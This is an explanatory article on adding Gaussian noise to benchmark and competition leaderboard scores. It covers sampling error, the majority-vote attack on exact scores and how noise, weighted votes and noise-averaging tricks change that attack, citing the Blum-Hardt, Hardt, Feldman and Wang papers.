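# Gaussian noise on leaderboard scores as a defence against test-set overfitting

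## How a reused test set loses its accuracy

Adding Gaussian noise to leaderboard scores is a defence against test-set overfitting, in which models come to look better on one fixed set of examples than they are on new ones. Before publishing each score, the organiser of a benchmark or competition adds a new random number drawn from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. This makes each published score slightly wrong but gives developers less information to fit their next model to. The amount of noise needed depends on how reusing a test set makes its scores less accurate.

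In a machine learning benchmark, developers do what they like with the training part of a dataset, and organisers rank their models on the test part in a public leaderboard (Hardt, 2025, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*). Organisers usually hide some or all of the test set. On Kaggle, a competition platform, participants receive the test inputs but not the answers, and they submit a file with one answer per example (Blum and Hardt, 2015, *The Ladder*). Other organisers also keep the inputs back and run the models themselves, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does in AITE, a programme it started in July 2026 (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). This secrecy keeps test examples out of the training data, but every score the organisers release still carries some information about the hidden examples.

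### Sampling error

The test set has n examples, and a model's test-set accuracy is the share of them it gets right. Its true accuracy is the share it would get right on unlimited fresh data from the same source. NIST's February 2026 guidance makes much the same distinction, using the terms benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Leaderboards report test-set accuracy, although anyone who intends to use the model wants to know its true accuracy.

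If a developer chose a model without using the test set, its test accuracy differs from its true accuracy only because of which n examples the organiser happened to draw. This difference is the sampling error. A model with true accuracy p gets each independently drawn example right with probability p, so its test accuracy has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). The standard deviation is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/(2√n), which is 2.2 percentage points for n = 500, 1.6 points for n = 1,000 and 0.5 points for n = 10,000. It shrinks as accuracy moves away from one half, to 0.9 points for a model at 90% on 1,000 examples.

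These figures are large compared with the margins between adjacent entries on a leaderboard. On a few thousand items, a 2-point gap between two language models is frequently within the noise, according to the paper on *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing such models. Comparing two good models is somewhat easier than the raw standard deviations suggest, because they tend to fail on the same examples and part of the chance error cancels. Blum and Hardt used a paired test, which takes advantage of this, on the top ten public entries in a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality. Even with 8,400 examples that had played no part in choosing those ten, only the entries ranked eighth and ninth differed significantly from the first after correction for the number of comparisons.

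### Many models, all chosen in advance

Suppose now that developers submit k models, and that they settled on all k before anyone saw a score. Some of the k will be lucky, and the more there are, the luckier the luckiest will be. Two standard results limit how bad this gets. Hoeffding's inequality covers a single model: the probability that its test-set accuracy misses its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). The union bound covers the collection, since the probability that at least one of k events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Together they give at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n) for the chance that any of the k scores is off by more than ε. Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

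ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) ).

The number of submissions appears only inside a logarithm, so the largest error grows roughly as √(log k / n). With δ at 5%, the formula guarantees these margins, in percentage points, for all k models at once:

| Test-set size n | k = 1 | k = 100 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6.1 | 9.1 | 11.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The margin less than doubles when the number of models rises from one to ten thousand. The guarantee is also conservative. The best of 100 random guessers on 1,000 two-choice questions will typically score about 54%, which is 4 points above its true accuracy and well inside the 6.4-point margin in the table. But Blum and Hardt proved that, even for models fixed beforehand, no method of estimating the best score among k models from n examples can have a worst-case error of smaller order than √(log k / n).

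### Submissions that depend on earlier scores

Developers submit a model, look at its score and decide what to try next. A submission chosen using earlier scores is called adaptive, and the first step of the argument above fails for adaptive submissions. That step uses Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes that the n examples are independent draws that played no part in choosing the model. The assumption is false once the developer has used scores on those examples to choose the model.

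If an organiser reports exact accuracy on a test with yes/no answers, a participant can work out the answer key from the scores alone. The participant submits any set of answers, then changes one answer and submits again. On a test of n examples, the score rises or falls by 1/n, which reveals the correct answer to that example. Repeating this for every example recovers the whole answer key after n + 1 submissions, and the next submission scores 100% even if the participant has no ability to answer new questions. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) gives an even more extreme construction for queries that can return any number between 0 and 1. The low-order digits of one answer can encode the entire test set, so the second query fits it perfectly.

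A milder version of this can happen without cheating. A developer tries a modification, keeps it if the score goes up and drops it if the score goes down. Some modifications that have no effect in general will raise the score because they happen to suit these particular n examples, and the developer will keep them. These lucky gains can add up when each new version builds on the last winner, whereas picking the best version from a list fixed in advance inflates the score only by that one version's luck.

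The union bound still works only if it counts every model that could have been submitted under every possible history of scores. Blum and Hardt organise this count as a branching tree. Accuracy on n examples can take n + 1 values, so k − 1 exact scores have (n + 1)^(k−1) possible histories, each of which might lead to a different k-th model. With n = 1,000 and k = 100, putting that number in place of k in the formula gives a margin of 59 points, which is too wide to be useful.

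The count also shows that what matters is how much the developer can learn from the feedback. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) applies it to AI research agents that learn one bit per submission, whether the new model beat the best so far. With 50 submissions, some 14 million histories can lead to the seventh improvement. Yet on 5,000 examples the guaranteed margin of error for that model is only 4.7 points, against 2.4 points for the first model.

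Without an accuracy guarantee, a test set may still give accurate scores, but adaptive queries can cause large errors. According to Smith, exact answers to k adaptive queries on n test examples can be off by an amount of order √(k/n), compared with √(log k / n) for queries fixed in advance. A simple attack that combines random answer files by majority vote is enough to show this. Ignoring constants, the first rate is about five times the second at k = 100 and more than thirty times at k = 10,000. Ordinary developers may not come near this worst case, and Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, describe the evidence from practice as often more reassuring.

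The organisers of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of grid puzzles whose rules must be inferred from a few examples, have still worried about overfitting. Its first version kept 100 tasks private for competitions. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) estimate that four competitions between 2020 and 2024 disclosed about 10,000 scores on those tasks. On so small a set, sampling error alone can have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the formula for models fixed in advance allows an error of 25 points across 10,000 models. Chollet and colleagues call the risk of tuning to these tasks substantial but do not measure how much tuning took place. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the case as an example of "a slow information leak". The pressure has continued on the successor benchmark, whose 2025 competition drew 15,154 entries from 1,455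 teams (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

### The usual countermeasures, and the proposal to add noise

The most direct remedy is to stop reusing examples. An organiser who expects k submissions can split the test set into k pieces and score each submission on a different piece, which restores the independence that Hoeffding's inequality requires. However, this makes the scores too imprecise to be practical. With n = 1,000 test examples and k = 100 submissions, each submission would be scored on ten examples, and its sampling error would have a standard deviation of up to 16 percentage points. Smith gives the error of this method as √(k log k / n), which is no better than the worst-case error of exact reuse.

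Competitions rely on simpler measures. Kaggle divides each test set into a public part, which feeds the live leaderboard, and a private part, which decides the final ranking after submissions close; the photo contest had 3,600 public and 8,400 private examples. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for ARC-AGI-2, with two sets of 120 tasks. A private set protects the final ranking but not the public leaderboard, and it suits a contest with a closing date better than a benchmark that stays open for years. Competitions also limit how often a participant may submit, which keeps k small. Blum and Hardt describe these limits as Kaggle's main measure against overfitting to the public leaderboard, but they also reduce feedback to people who would have used it harmlessly. Finally, competitions round scores. When Blum and Hardt wrote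 their paper, Kaggle rounded to 0.00001, which is too fine to hide even one changed answer among 4,000, since that moves accuracy by 0.00025. They showed that even a step as coarse as 1/√n, or 1.6 points on 4,000 examples, does not stop the majority-vote attack.

To add Gaussian noise, the organiser computes the test-set accuracy, adds a fresh draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and reports the sum. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) simulated this defence against an attacker, and *Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith and Ullman, 2025), a university lecture, presents it as an improvement on exact feedback for competitions. Rounding scores to a known grid still lets a participant detect a tiny change when the score lies near a boundary between two rounded values. Gaussian noise creates no such boundary. Changing one answer on a 1,000-example test set shifts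 the centre of the reported score by 0.1 percentage points, which noise of a point or two will usually hide.

Raising σ, the standard deviation of the noise, reduces both leakage and precision. Leakage is the extent to which reported scores help a developer fit the test set. It results in submissions whose test-set accuracy exceeds their true accuracy by more than sampling error would explain. Precision is how close a reported score is to the accuracy it represents. Smith and Ullman therefore write the total error as the sum of an overfitting term, which falls as σ grows, and a noise term equal to σ.

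Noise of 2 points is large compared with the sampling error on a test set of 10,000 examples, but small compared with the sampling error on one of 100. The noise multiple c is the standard deviation of the added noise divided by that of the sampling error. The sampling error on n examples has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n). Using this maximum, the noise has standard deviation σ = c/(2√n), and c = 0 means exact feedback. On 1,000 examples, c = 1 adds noise of 1.6 points and c = 3 adds 4.7 points; on 10,000 examples, c = 3 adds only 1.5. Since the two errors are independent, their variances add, and the reported score of a model fixed in advance has a standard deviation of √(1 + c²)/(2√n) around its true accuracy. For n = 1,000, this is 2.2 points at c = 1 and 5.0 points at c = 3.

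Using the ratio also avoids confusing two scoring scales. Hardt's simulation code scores answer files from −1 to 1. The sampling error of a random file on that scale is 1/√n, so the noise of 3/√n in those experiments corresponds to c = 3. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, the sampling error is half as large, so noise of 3/√n would mean c = 6.

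## The majority-vote attack on exact scores

In 2015, Blum and Hardt described a short attack that can make exact feedback wrong by an amount of order √(k/n). The attacker needs no model or training data and does not have to read the test questions.

### The procedure

Suppose the test has n yes/no questions, with the answers coded 1 and 0. The attacker then proceeds as follows.

1. Write k answer files, filling in every answer by coin flip.
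2. Submit them and note the scores.
3. Keep the files that got at least half the answers right.
4. For each question, take the answer that most of the kept files give, and submit the result.

Blum and Hardt call this the boosting attack, after the machine learning technique that combines many weak predictors into a strong one. It is also known as the majority attack.

Discarding the low-scoring files wastes information. A file that scores 48% is as informative as one that scores 52%, because swapping every 0 and 1 in it produces a file that scores 52%. The attacker can make this swap without using another submission, and the code Hardt published in 2017 does so.

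In an example with a five-question test, the attacker submits three random files and flips the answers in the one that scores below half.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden answers | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| File A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3/5 |
| File B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/5 |
| File C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/5 |
| File C, flipped | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3/5 |
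| Majority of A, B and flipped C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4/5 |

No file in the vote gets more than three answers right, yet their majority vote gets four right. Averaged over all possible coin flips, three files on a five-question test give a final accuracy of 77%. On a sixth question outside the test, all three files would contain fresh coin flips, so their majority would be right half the time.

### How large the gain is

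The test-set accuracy of a random file varies around 1/2 with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). On average, a normally distributed quantity lies √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations from its mean. After the attacker flips every file that scores below 1/2, the average accuracy across all the files is therefore about 1/2 + 0.4/√n, or 50.6% for n = 4,000.

Now take a single question. It receives k votes, each right with probability 1/2 + 0.4/√n, and the votes are independent because the attacker filled in each file separately. The number of right votes has a mean of k/2 + 0.4k/√n and a standard deviation of about √k/2. The mean thus lies 0.8√(k/n) standard deviations above k/2, the point at which the majority turns from wrong to right. Writing Φ for the normal distribution function, the final file has an expected test-set accuracy of

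Φ( √( 2k / (πn) ) ).

At k = n this is about 79%, while the true accuracy is still 50%. When k is much smaller than n, the formula is close to 1/2 + (1/π)√(k/n), so the inflation is about 0.64√k times the standard deviation of the sampling error, whatever the size of the test set. If the attacker discards the low-scoring files instead of flipping them, only about k/2 files vote, and the formula becomes Φ(√(k/(πn))).

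For n = 4,000 the formulas give the accuracies below. The last column shows the cruder attack of changing one answer at a time.

| Random files or single changes (k) | Discard files below half | Flip files below half | Change one answer at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 52.2% | 53.2% | 50.5% |
| 400 | 57.1% | 60.0% | 55.0% |
| 1,000 | 61.1% | 65.5% | 62.5% |
| 2,000 | 65.5% | 71.4% | 75.0% |
| 4,000 | 71.4% | 78.8% | 100% |

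The majority vote does better than changing one answer at a time until the number of submissions passes about three eighths of the test-set size, and most participants would submit fewer times than that.

The k random files do not depend on any score, so the bound for models fixed in advance applies to them. With k = n = 4,000, there is at least a 95% chance that none of their scores is off by more than 3.9 points, and the best of them will typically score about 53%. Only the final file is adaptive, meaning it depends on earlier scores, and that one step inflates its score by 29 points.

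### Demonstrations

Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the public leaderboard, about the same split as in the Kaggle photo contest. The attacker does not need to know which 4,000. Public scores contain no information about the other 8,000 labels, so the final file stays at chance on those, while its public score is strongly biased in the attacker's favour. The Ladder, which reports a score only when it clearly beats the previous best, resisted the attack well in the same simulation, though Hardt later devised a shifted version that works against it.

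Hardt also presented the 4,000-label simulation in 2015 as a cautionary tale about a newcomer who climbs a public leaderboard with random guesses and whose score falls back to chance when the competition closes. Hardt considers the method natural enough that an analyst might use it unwittingly. This seems plausible, since combining the submissions that scored well is an ordinary way to build a better model.

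A second demonstration from that year used a model of the Heritage Health Prize, a two-year Kaggle competition with a prize pool of 3 million dollars. Because the answers were positive numbers instead of yes/no labels, Hardt started from two complete candidate files. Each submission took every entry at random from one candidate or the other. The score measured error, so Hardt kept the submissions whose error was below the average of the two candidates' errors. The final file took each entry from the candidate that most of the kept submissions had used for it.

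In about 700 submissions, the attack lowered the public score from 0.462311, which would have ranked 146th, to 0.451868, which would have ranked 6th. That number of submissions is plausible, since one real team had made 671. Reaching first place took many more. Kaggle had not published the answers, so Hardt reconstructed plausible ones from what it had released, and the exact ranks depend on modelling assumptions. The attack would not have won any money, because the private part of the test set decided the prizes.

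### Why rounding does not stop it

The attack only uses whether each score is above or below one half. On 4,000 examples, rounding scores to five digits never changes this.

The attack would also work with much coarser scores. Blum and Hardt state that the gain is still of order √(k/n) if each reported score is within 1/√n of the test-set accuracy. Rounding to 0.00001 meets this condition for any test set of up to ten billion examples. The attack tolerates this much error because the accuracy of a random file typically differs from one half by about 1/(2√n). An error much smaller than that puts a file on the wrong side of one half only if its accuracy was already very close to one half, and such a file contributes almost nothing to the vote.

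Rounding in steps of 1/√n can even help the attacker. Each step equals two standard deviations of the sampling error, so if 50% is one of the rounded values, about 68% of random files show a score of 50%, and the attacker leaves them out. The remaining 32% lie on average 1.5 standard deviations from one half, so each of their votes carries almost twice the usual advantage. With k = n, a majority vote over these files reaches about 80%, slightly more than the plain vote gets from exact scores, because the rounding has removed the votes that were mostly chance.

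Blum and Hardt did not prove their claim, but Hardt proved a slightly different version in 2017. The proof assumes that k ≤ n and that every reported score is within 1/(2√n) of the test-set accuracy. The attacker keeps only files whose reported accuracy is at least 1/√n above one half, so each of these files must have a real advantage of at least 1/(2√n) on the test set. A fixed share of the random files meets this threshold, and the same counting of votes as above gives a gain of order √(k/n). That share is only about one file in 44 if the scores are exact, so the proof shows how the gain grows but gives little indication of its size in practice.

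The proof applies to any way of producing scores, including rounding and adding random errors, that reliably keeps all k reported scores within one standard deviation of sampling error of the exact test-set scores. A defence that answers every submission therefore has to distort the scores by more than that, which is why Gaussian noise on the scale of the sampling error is a natural candidate.

### Better votes and more classes

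The plain majority counts a file that scored 50.1% as much as one that scored 52%. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, weight the votes instead. For each question, their attack picks the answer that would make the observed votes most probable, given each file's score. With two classes, this means weighting each file by the logarithm of the ratio of its accuracy to its error rate, as AdaBoost does. In their simulations the weighted vote beat the plain one. Repeating the calculation above with these weights gives an accuracy of about Φ(√(k/n)), or 84% at k = n, so the attacker needs roughly a third fewer submissions for the same accuracy.

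The same paper also covers test sets where each example has m possible labels instead of two, as in image classification. Random guessing is then right with probability 1/m, and the scores of random files are less spread out, with a standard deviation of about 1/√(mn). ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, has 50,000 test images and 1,000 classes, so a random file gets about 50 images right, give or take 7. The votes are also split among 1,000 classes, so after 5,200 random files each image has only about five votes for its correct class and about as many for each of the 999 wrong ones.

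Feldman and colleagues proved that an attacker who starts with no knowledge of the labels can gain at most on the order of √(k/(mn)), up to logarithmic factors, when k is below about n/m. The number of submissions needed for a given gain therefore grows at least in proportion to m. For larger k, the limit is on the order of k/n, or roughly one more correct answer per submission. Their attack gained only √(k/(m²n)), which would make the required number of submissions grow with the square of m. In simulations on 100,000 examples, that number grew roughly as m to the power 1.2 or 1.3.

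This left a gap between the attack and the limit, and Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *Open Problem*, invited researchers to close it. Acharya and Suresh (2019), in *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries*, did so with an efficient attack that gains at least (1/8)√(k/(mn)) for k up to about n/(2m). With a single submission, the attacker answers "class 1" to everything, keeps those answers if the score is at least 1/m, and otherwise switches them all to class 2. With more submissions, the attacker splits the examples into blocks and does much the same in each. The attack uses no random files. So the protection grows only in proportion to the number of classes. A multiple-choice test with four options would require only about twice as many submissions as a yes/no test, which is a weak defence.

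Acharya and Suresh also found that choosing the k submissions adaptively improves the attack by at most logarithmic factors. As in the original attack, only the final file needs to depend on the scores.

These limits apply to an attacker with no prior knowledge, but real participants usually have a good model. Feldman and colleagues tested how much a model helps on ImageNet, using a standard network that classified 75.1% of the test images correctly. The attack had the network's scores for every class and 5,200 submissions, and results were averaged over ten runs. Using the scores only as starting probabilities raised accuracy by 0.42 percentage points. Attacking only the 10,000 images on which the network was least confident raised it by 1.44 points. Also restricting the choice on those images to the network's two highest-scoring classes raised it by 3.0 points, or about 1,500 more images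 classified correctly.

This last step leaves two candidate classes per image, which turns the problem back into a yes/no test, as Hardt's two candidate files did for the Heritage prize. The attacker gives up on every image whose correct class is not among the two, but the network's top two include the correct class for 85.3% of the full test set. Feldman and colleagues suggest reading n as the number of examples that are still hard for the attacker, and m as the number of labels that remain plausible for those examples. On a benchmark where good models narrow the choice to two answers, a long list of classes therefore offers little extra protection against a deliberate attack. Feldman and colleagues also judge that a well-meaning developer is unlikely to carry out an attack on ImageNet that combines all these steps by accident, because it takes too much design.

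## What Gaussian noise does to the attack

Suppose the organiser adds Gaussian noise to every score and the attacker runs the same majority attack, in the version that flips low-scoring files. The noise pushes some scores to the wrong side of one half. The attacker misjudges one file in four when the noise is as large as the sampling error (c = 1), and two in five when it is three times as large (c = 3). Random guessing would be wrong for half of the files, so even at c = 3 the scores contain some information about the hidden answers, and the vote combines it across many files.

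### The accuracy that remains

Noise with c times the standard deviation of a random file's test-set score multiplies the variance of the reported score by 1 + c². On average, only 1/(1 + c²) of any reported difference from one half is real. At c = 3, a file reported as 5 points above one half is expected to be only half a point above it on the test set.

The reported differences are also larger than before, by a factor of √(1 + c²), which partly makes up for this. After flipping, a file's average real advantage is therefore 0.4/√n divided by √(1 + c²). Counting votes as in the case of exact scores, the final file has an expected test-set accuracy of

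Φ( √( 2k / (πn(1 + c²)) ) ).

This is the earlier formula with k/(1 + c²) in place of k. The noise has the same effect as removing a fixed share of the attacker's submissions: half at c = 1, four fifths at c = 2 and nine tenths at c = 3.

| Number of submissions | Exact scores | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = n/10 | 60.0% | 57.1% | 54.5% | 53.2% |
| k = n | 78.8% | 71.4% | 63.9% | 60.0% |
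| k = 10n | 99.4% | 96.3% | 87.0% | 78.8% |

An attacker can completely cancel the protection from c = 3 by making ten times as many submissions, as the bottom-right and middle-left cells of the table show. Enough submissions can overcome any fixed noise multiple, so c has to increase with k.

When k is much smaller than n, the noise multiplies the inflation by 1/√(1 + c²). This removes 29% of the inflation at c = 1, 55% at c = 2, 68% at c = 3 and 80% at c = 5. Beyond about c = 3, the remaining inflation is roughly proportional to 1/c, so the organiser has to double the noise to halve the inflation.

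At c = 1, about a third of the scores are too far from the exact scores for Hardt's proof to apply, but the attack reaches 71% at k = n.

### Attacks that need precise scores

Noise does much more damage to the attack that changes one answer at a time. On a 1,000-question test, one change moves the score by 0.1 points, and the standard deviation of the noise at c = 1 is about 16 times as large. Even a participant who knew the exact score of the starting file would need about 1,000 noisy scores of the changed file to be 98% sure of a single answer. Recovering the whole key would take about a million submissions at c = 1 and nine million at c = 3.

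Noise also defeats cleverer ways of recovering the key. As Feldman and colleagues recount, mathematicians have known since the 1960s that the exact scores of on the order of n/log n random files can determine every answer on a yes/no test with n questions. With 1,000 questions, the key is 1,000 bits long and an exact score carries about 6 bits of information about it, so an attacker needs at least 170 or so random files. A noisy score carries at most ½·log₂(1 + 1/c²) bits, which is 0.5 bits at c = 1 and 0.08 bits at c = 3. This raises the minimum to 2,000 random files at c = 1 and about 13,000 at c = 3.

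The majority vote tolerates noise better because it needs only a tiny advantage on each question, without learning any answer with confidence. Each noisy score contributes to that advantage on all n questions at once.

### Hardt's simulation

Hardt tested the effect of noise in 2017 and printed the code for the attack, which is 16 lines of Python. The code draws n random hidden labels, each −1 or 1, and k random answer files coded the same way. For each file, it multiplies each answer by its label, averages the products to get a correlation between −1 and 1, and adds Gaussian noise to that correlation. It then flips the answers in every file whose noisy correlation is zero or less, takes a majority vote across all the files, and returns the share of questions the final file gets wrong. The code's description calls this output the bias, but it is an error rate, so 50% means the attack gained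 nothing.

Hardt ran 100 independent repetitions of each setting. One set of plots varies the number of submissions, with curves for no noise, noise of 1/√n and noise of 3/√n. The curve without noise is the lowest and the curve for 3/√n the highest, as expected if the plots show the error rate that the code returns. A second set varies the noise level for several fixed numbers of submissions. Hardt concluded that noise of 3/√n "mostly neutralizes" the attack and that there appears to be a "sweet spot" at three standard deviations, where the noise is still small for large n.

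At k = n, the formula above predicts an error rate of 21% without noise, 29% with noise of 1/√n and 40% with noise of 3/√n. An honest guesser would get 50%, so noise of 3/√n cuts the attack's gain from 29 points to 10. "Mostly" therefore means that about two thirds of the gain has gone. The predicted gain falls smoothly as c rises, with no threshold at three standard deviations. The sweet spot is a judgement about when more noise stops being worth its drawbacks, and organisers who expect many more submissions than test examples would have reason to judge differently.

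A smaller demonstration in Ullman's 2017 talk, *Preventing False Discovery via Differential Privacy*, gave similar results. The test score of a majority vote over random classifiers overstated the vote's true accuracy by about 10 points without noise and about 6 points with some noise. Smith and Ullman give the same two figures for n = 1,000 and k = 100. For those values, the formula predicts an inflation of 10 points with exact scores and 6 points when c is about 1.3, which means noise of about 2 points. The match is only rough, because chance moves a single run on 1,000 examples by a point or two.

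### The units of the noise

Hardt's noise levels are easy to misread because the paper mostly describes models by their error rate, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the code adds noise to a correlation, where every difference is twice as large. Noise of 3/√n in the code (c = 3) is 1.5/√n in accuracy, or 1.5 percentage points on 10,000 examples.

An organiser who took 3/√n from the paper and added noise of that size directly to accuracies would be using c = 6. On 10,000 examples the noise would be 3 points, and it would divide the effective number of submissions by 37 instead of 10. The leaderboard would be safer against the attack than Hardt's plots suggest, but its scores would be twice as imprecise.

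### What the simulation covers

The simulated leaderboard directly tests plain Gaussian noise because it returns a noisy score for every submission. It is a less direct test of the paper's proposed algorithm, the Shaky Ladder, which reports a new score only after a clear improvement and uses Laplace noise. Hardt also simulated the plain attack instead of the shifted version that works against the Ladder. The number of scores the shifted attack can extract depends on the leaderboard's step size, which has no standard setting, so Hardt found it more transparent to vary k directly.

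Leaderboard error is the largest gap, over time, between the reported best score and the true score of the best model so far. Hardt proved that the Shaky Ladder keeps this error to the order of 1/n^0.4, up to logarithmic factors. Because noise of order 1/√n already hurts the majority attack so much, Hardt suggested that an error of that order might be achievable, but noted that stronger lower bounds for adaptive data analysis could refute this.

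The simulation is limited evidence for the conjecture. If the leaderboard returns a score for every submission, noise of c/(2√n) with constant c still lets the inflation grow with √k, so the attack eventually succeeds. The conjecture can hold only if the leaderboard also limits how many informative scores it returns.

The simulated attacker was also simple. It knew nothing about the questions, gave every file an equal vote and submitted each file once. Changing any of these changes how well the noise works.

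### Weighting the votes

Feldman and colleagues proved that, for random files and exact scores, no attack that decides each question separately can beat their weighted vote. Noise makes the weights less reliable but does not remove their advantage.

Smith and Ullman give a simple version of the weighted vote. The attacker multiplies each file's answers, coded as −1 and 1, by the amount by which the file's reported score exceeds one half, adds up the results for each question, and answers according to the sign of the total. A file below one half gets a negative weight, which flips it automatically. With noisy scores, the expected advantage of each file is its reported difference from one half divided by 1 + c². This factor is the same for all files and does not affect the sign of the total, so the attacker does not even need to know how much noise the organiser adds. The expected accuracy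 is

Φ( √( k / (n(1 + c²)) ) ).

The weighted vote thus does as well as a plain vote with π/2, or about 1.57, times as many submissions, whatever the noise. At k = n and c = 3, it reaches 62.4% instead of 60.0%. To hold the weighted vote to 60.0%, the organiser would need to raise c to about 3.8.

The attacker needs to know the noise level only when combining the votes with other evidence, such as a model's estimate of how likely each answer is. Treating noisy scores as exact would then give the votes 1 + c² times too much weight, leaving the model's estimates with little effect on the result.

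### The strongest possible attacker

Wang, Lei and Fienberg (2016), in *A Minimax Theory for Adaptive Data Analysis*, studied how much any attacker could overfit when the scores have Gaussian noise added. They assumed that the queries, here the test-set scores, jointly follow a normal distribution. They measured overfitting by the bias of the last query, which is the expected gap between its value on the sample and its true value.

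Their results give the bias after k earlier queries, in units of the sampling error's standard deviation. If the queries are independent of one another, as random files are, the attacker can achieve a bias of √(k/(1 + c²)). If the attacker fixes the queries in advance but they need not be independent, the bias is at most √k/c. If each query may depend on all the earlier noisy answers, the bias is at most √(k(1 + c²))/c².

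For 100 submissions on 10,000 examples with c = 3, these three limits are 1.6, 1.7 and 1.8 percentage points. In the same setting, the plain vote gains 1.0 points and the weighted vote gains 1.3. The weighted vote gains less than the first limit because each answer in a file must be yes or no, whereas Wang and colleagues let the attacker combine earlier queries in any proportions.

At this noise level, an attacker gains very little by adapting every submission instead of only the last one. Wang and colleagues make the same point in general terms. The upper limit is much looser when the noise is small. At c = 1, it is twice what independent queries can achieve.

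Wang and colleagues acknowledge that normality is a strong assumption. It holds approximately for random files on a large test set, but an attacker could choose files for which it fails. These figures are therefore a guide to how much a better attack could gain, and they do not guarantee anything about a real leaderboard.

### Attackers who already have a good model

An attacker with a good model can concentrate on the questions that are hardest for the model, as Feldman and colleagues did with a fifth of the ImageNet test set. This has a drawback when the scores are noisy.

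Suppose the attacker varies the answers only on a share d of the questions, each with two candidate answers of which one is right. Random choices on those questions move the score by only √d times as much as random choices on all of them, while the noise stays the same. The expected accuracy on the contested questions becomes

Φ( √( 2k / (πn(d + c²)) ) ),

and the noise divides the effective number of submissions by 1 + c²/d instead of 1 + c². With d = 0.2, as on ImageNet, c = 1 divides it by 6 and c = 3 by 46.

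With 5,000 submissions on 50,000 examples and exact scores, a plain vote on this fifth of the questions would raise overall accuracy by 4.3 points. Noise at c = 1 would cut the gain to 1.8 points, and c = 3 would cut it to 0.7. On a test set this large, c = 3 adds noise of only 0.7 points. The calculation somewhat overstates the attacker's gains, because the right answer is not always one of the two candidates. It suggests that Hardt's assumption of a coin-flipping attacker leads to an underestimate of how well noise protects a benchmark where most answers are already settled.

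The same should hold for the attack that Allouah and Duchi ran on four language-model benchmarks in 2026. They submitted routers, which send each prompt to one of two language models at random, so a router's score varies only through the prompts on which the two models get different results. Allouah and Duchi restricted which scores the attacker saw but did not add noise to them, so we can so far only calculate how much adding noise would help on those benchmarks.

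### Averaging the noise away

If the organiser draws fresh noise for every submission, a participant can submit the same file several times and average the scores. Averaging m scores divides the standard deviation of the noise by √m. Nine copies reduce c = 3 to the equivalent of c = 1, and 36 copies reduce it to c = 1/2.

This looks like an obvious way to defeat the noise, but it is a poor use of submissions for the majority attack. An attacker with k submissions who sends each file m times can test only k/m different files. The noise in each average is equivalent to a noise multiple of c/√m, and the effective number of submissions is

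(k/m) / (1 + c²/m) = k / (m + c²).

This is largest at m = 1, because each new random file adds information about the answers along with a new draw of noise, while a repeated file adds only the noise. The next table compares the attacks at k = n.

| Attack | Exact scores | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 78.8% | 71.4% | 60.0% |
| Weighted vote | 84.1% | 76.0% | 62.4% |
| Weighted vote, each file sent four times | 69.1% | 67.3% | 60.9% |

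Averaging becomes a real threat when an attacker can resubmit the same file freely. If a competition's limit counted only distinct files, for instance, the attacker could average each score until it was almost exact, and the noise would give no protection. Averaging also helps a participant who wants to know one file's test-set score more precisely than the organiser intends. This might be an honest developer comparing two models, who would then be selecting on something close to the exact score.

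### Fixing the noise for each file

An organiser can prevent simple averaging by seeding the random number generator with the submitted answers and a secret key, so that the same answers always receive the same noise.

Diffix, a system that answers statistical questions about personal records, adds what its designers call sticky noise. *Diffix Elm* (2022) explains that the same query always produces the same noise, so repeating it reveals nothing new. But an attacker can ask almost the same question in another way. *When the signal is in the noise* (2018) obtained independent noise samples from Diffix by repeating queries with slight changes.

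A leaderboard participant needs no skill to get entirely new noise, because changing one answer on a 1,000-question test is enough and barely changes the exact score. They can submit 36 versions of a model's answers, each with a different answer changed, and average out the noise almost as well as if the same file had received new noise each time. Getting new noise is even easier if the organiser derives it from the uploaded model instead of its answers, because a tiny change to one parameter would usually leave every answer the same.

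The organiser might respond by giving similar files the same noise, but the attack does not need similar files. *Diffix-Birch* (2018) describes a split averaging attack, in which the analyst counts the members of a computer science department of a given age, counts those not of that age, and adds the two counts. Repeating this with other ages gives the same underlying total with new noise each time.

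A leaderboard has an equivalent. The participant picks half of the questions at random and submits four files:

1. the model's answers on the chosen half, and "yes" everywhere else;
2. "yes" on the chosen half, and the model's answers everywhere else;
3. the model's answers on the chosen half, and "no" everywhere else;
4. "no" on the chosen half, and the model's answers everywhere else.

On every question, two of the four files contain the model's answer, one contains yes and one contains no. Exactly one of the last two is right, so the four accuracies add up to twice the model's accuracy plus 1. Subtracting 1 from the sum of the four reported scores and halving the result gives an estimate of the model's accuracy with the same amount of noise as a single score. Choosing another random half of the questions gives another independent estimate. Each file differs from the model's answers on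 roughly a quarter of the questions, too many for a near-duplicate check to catch.

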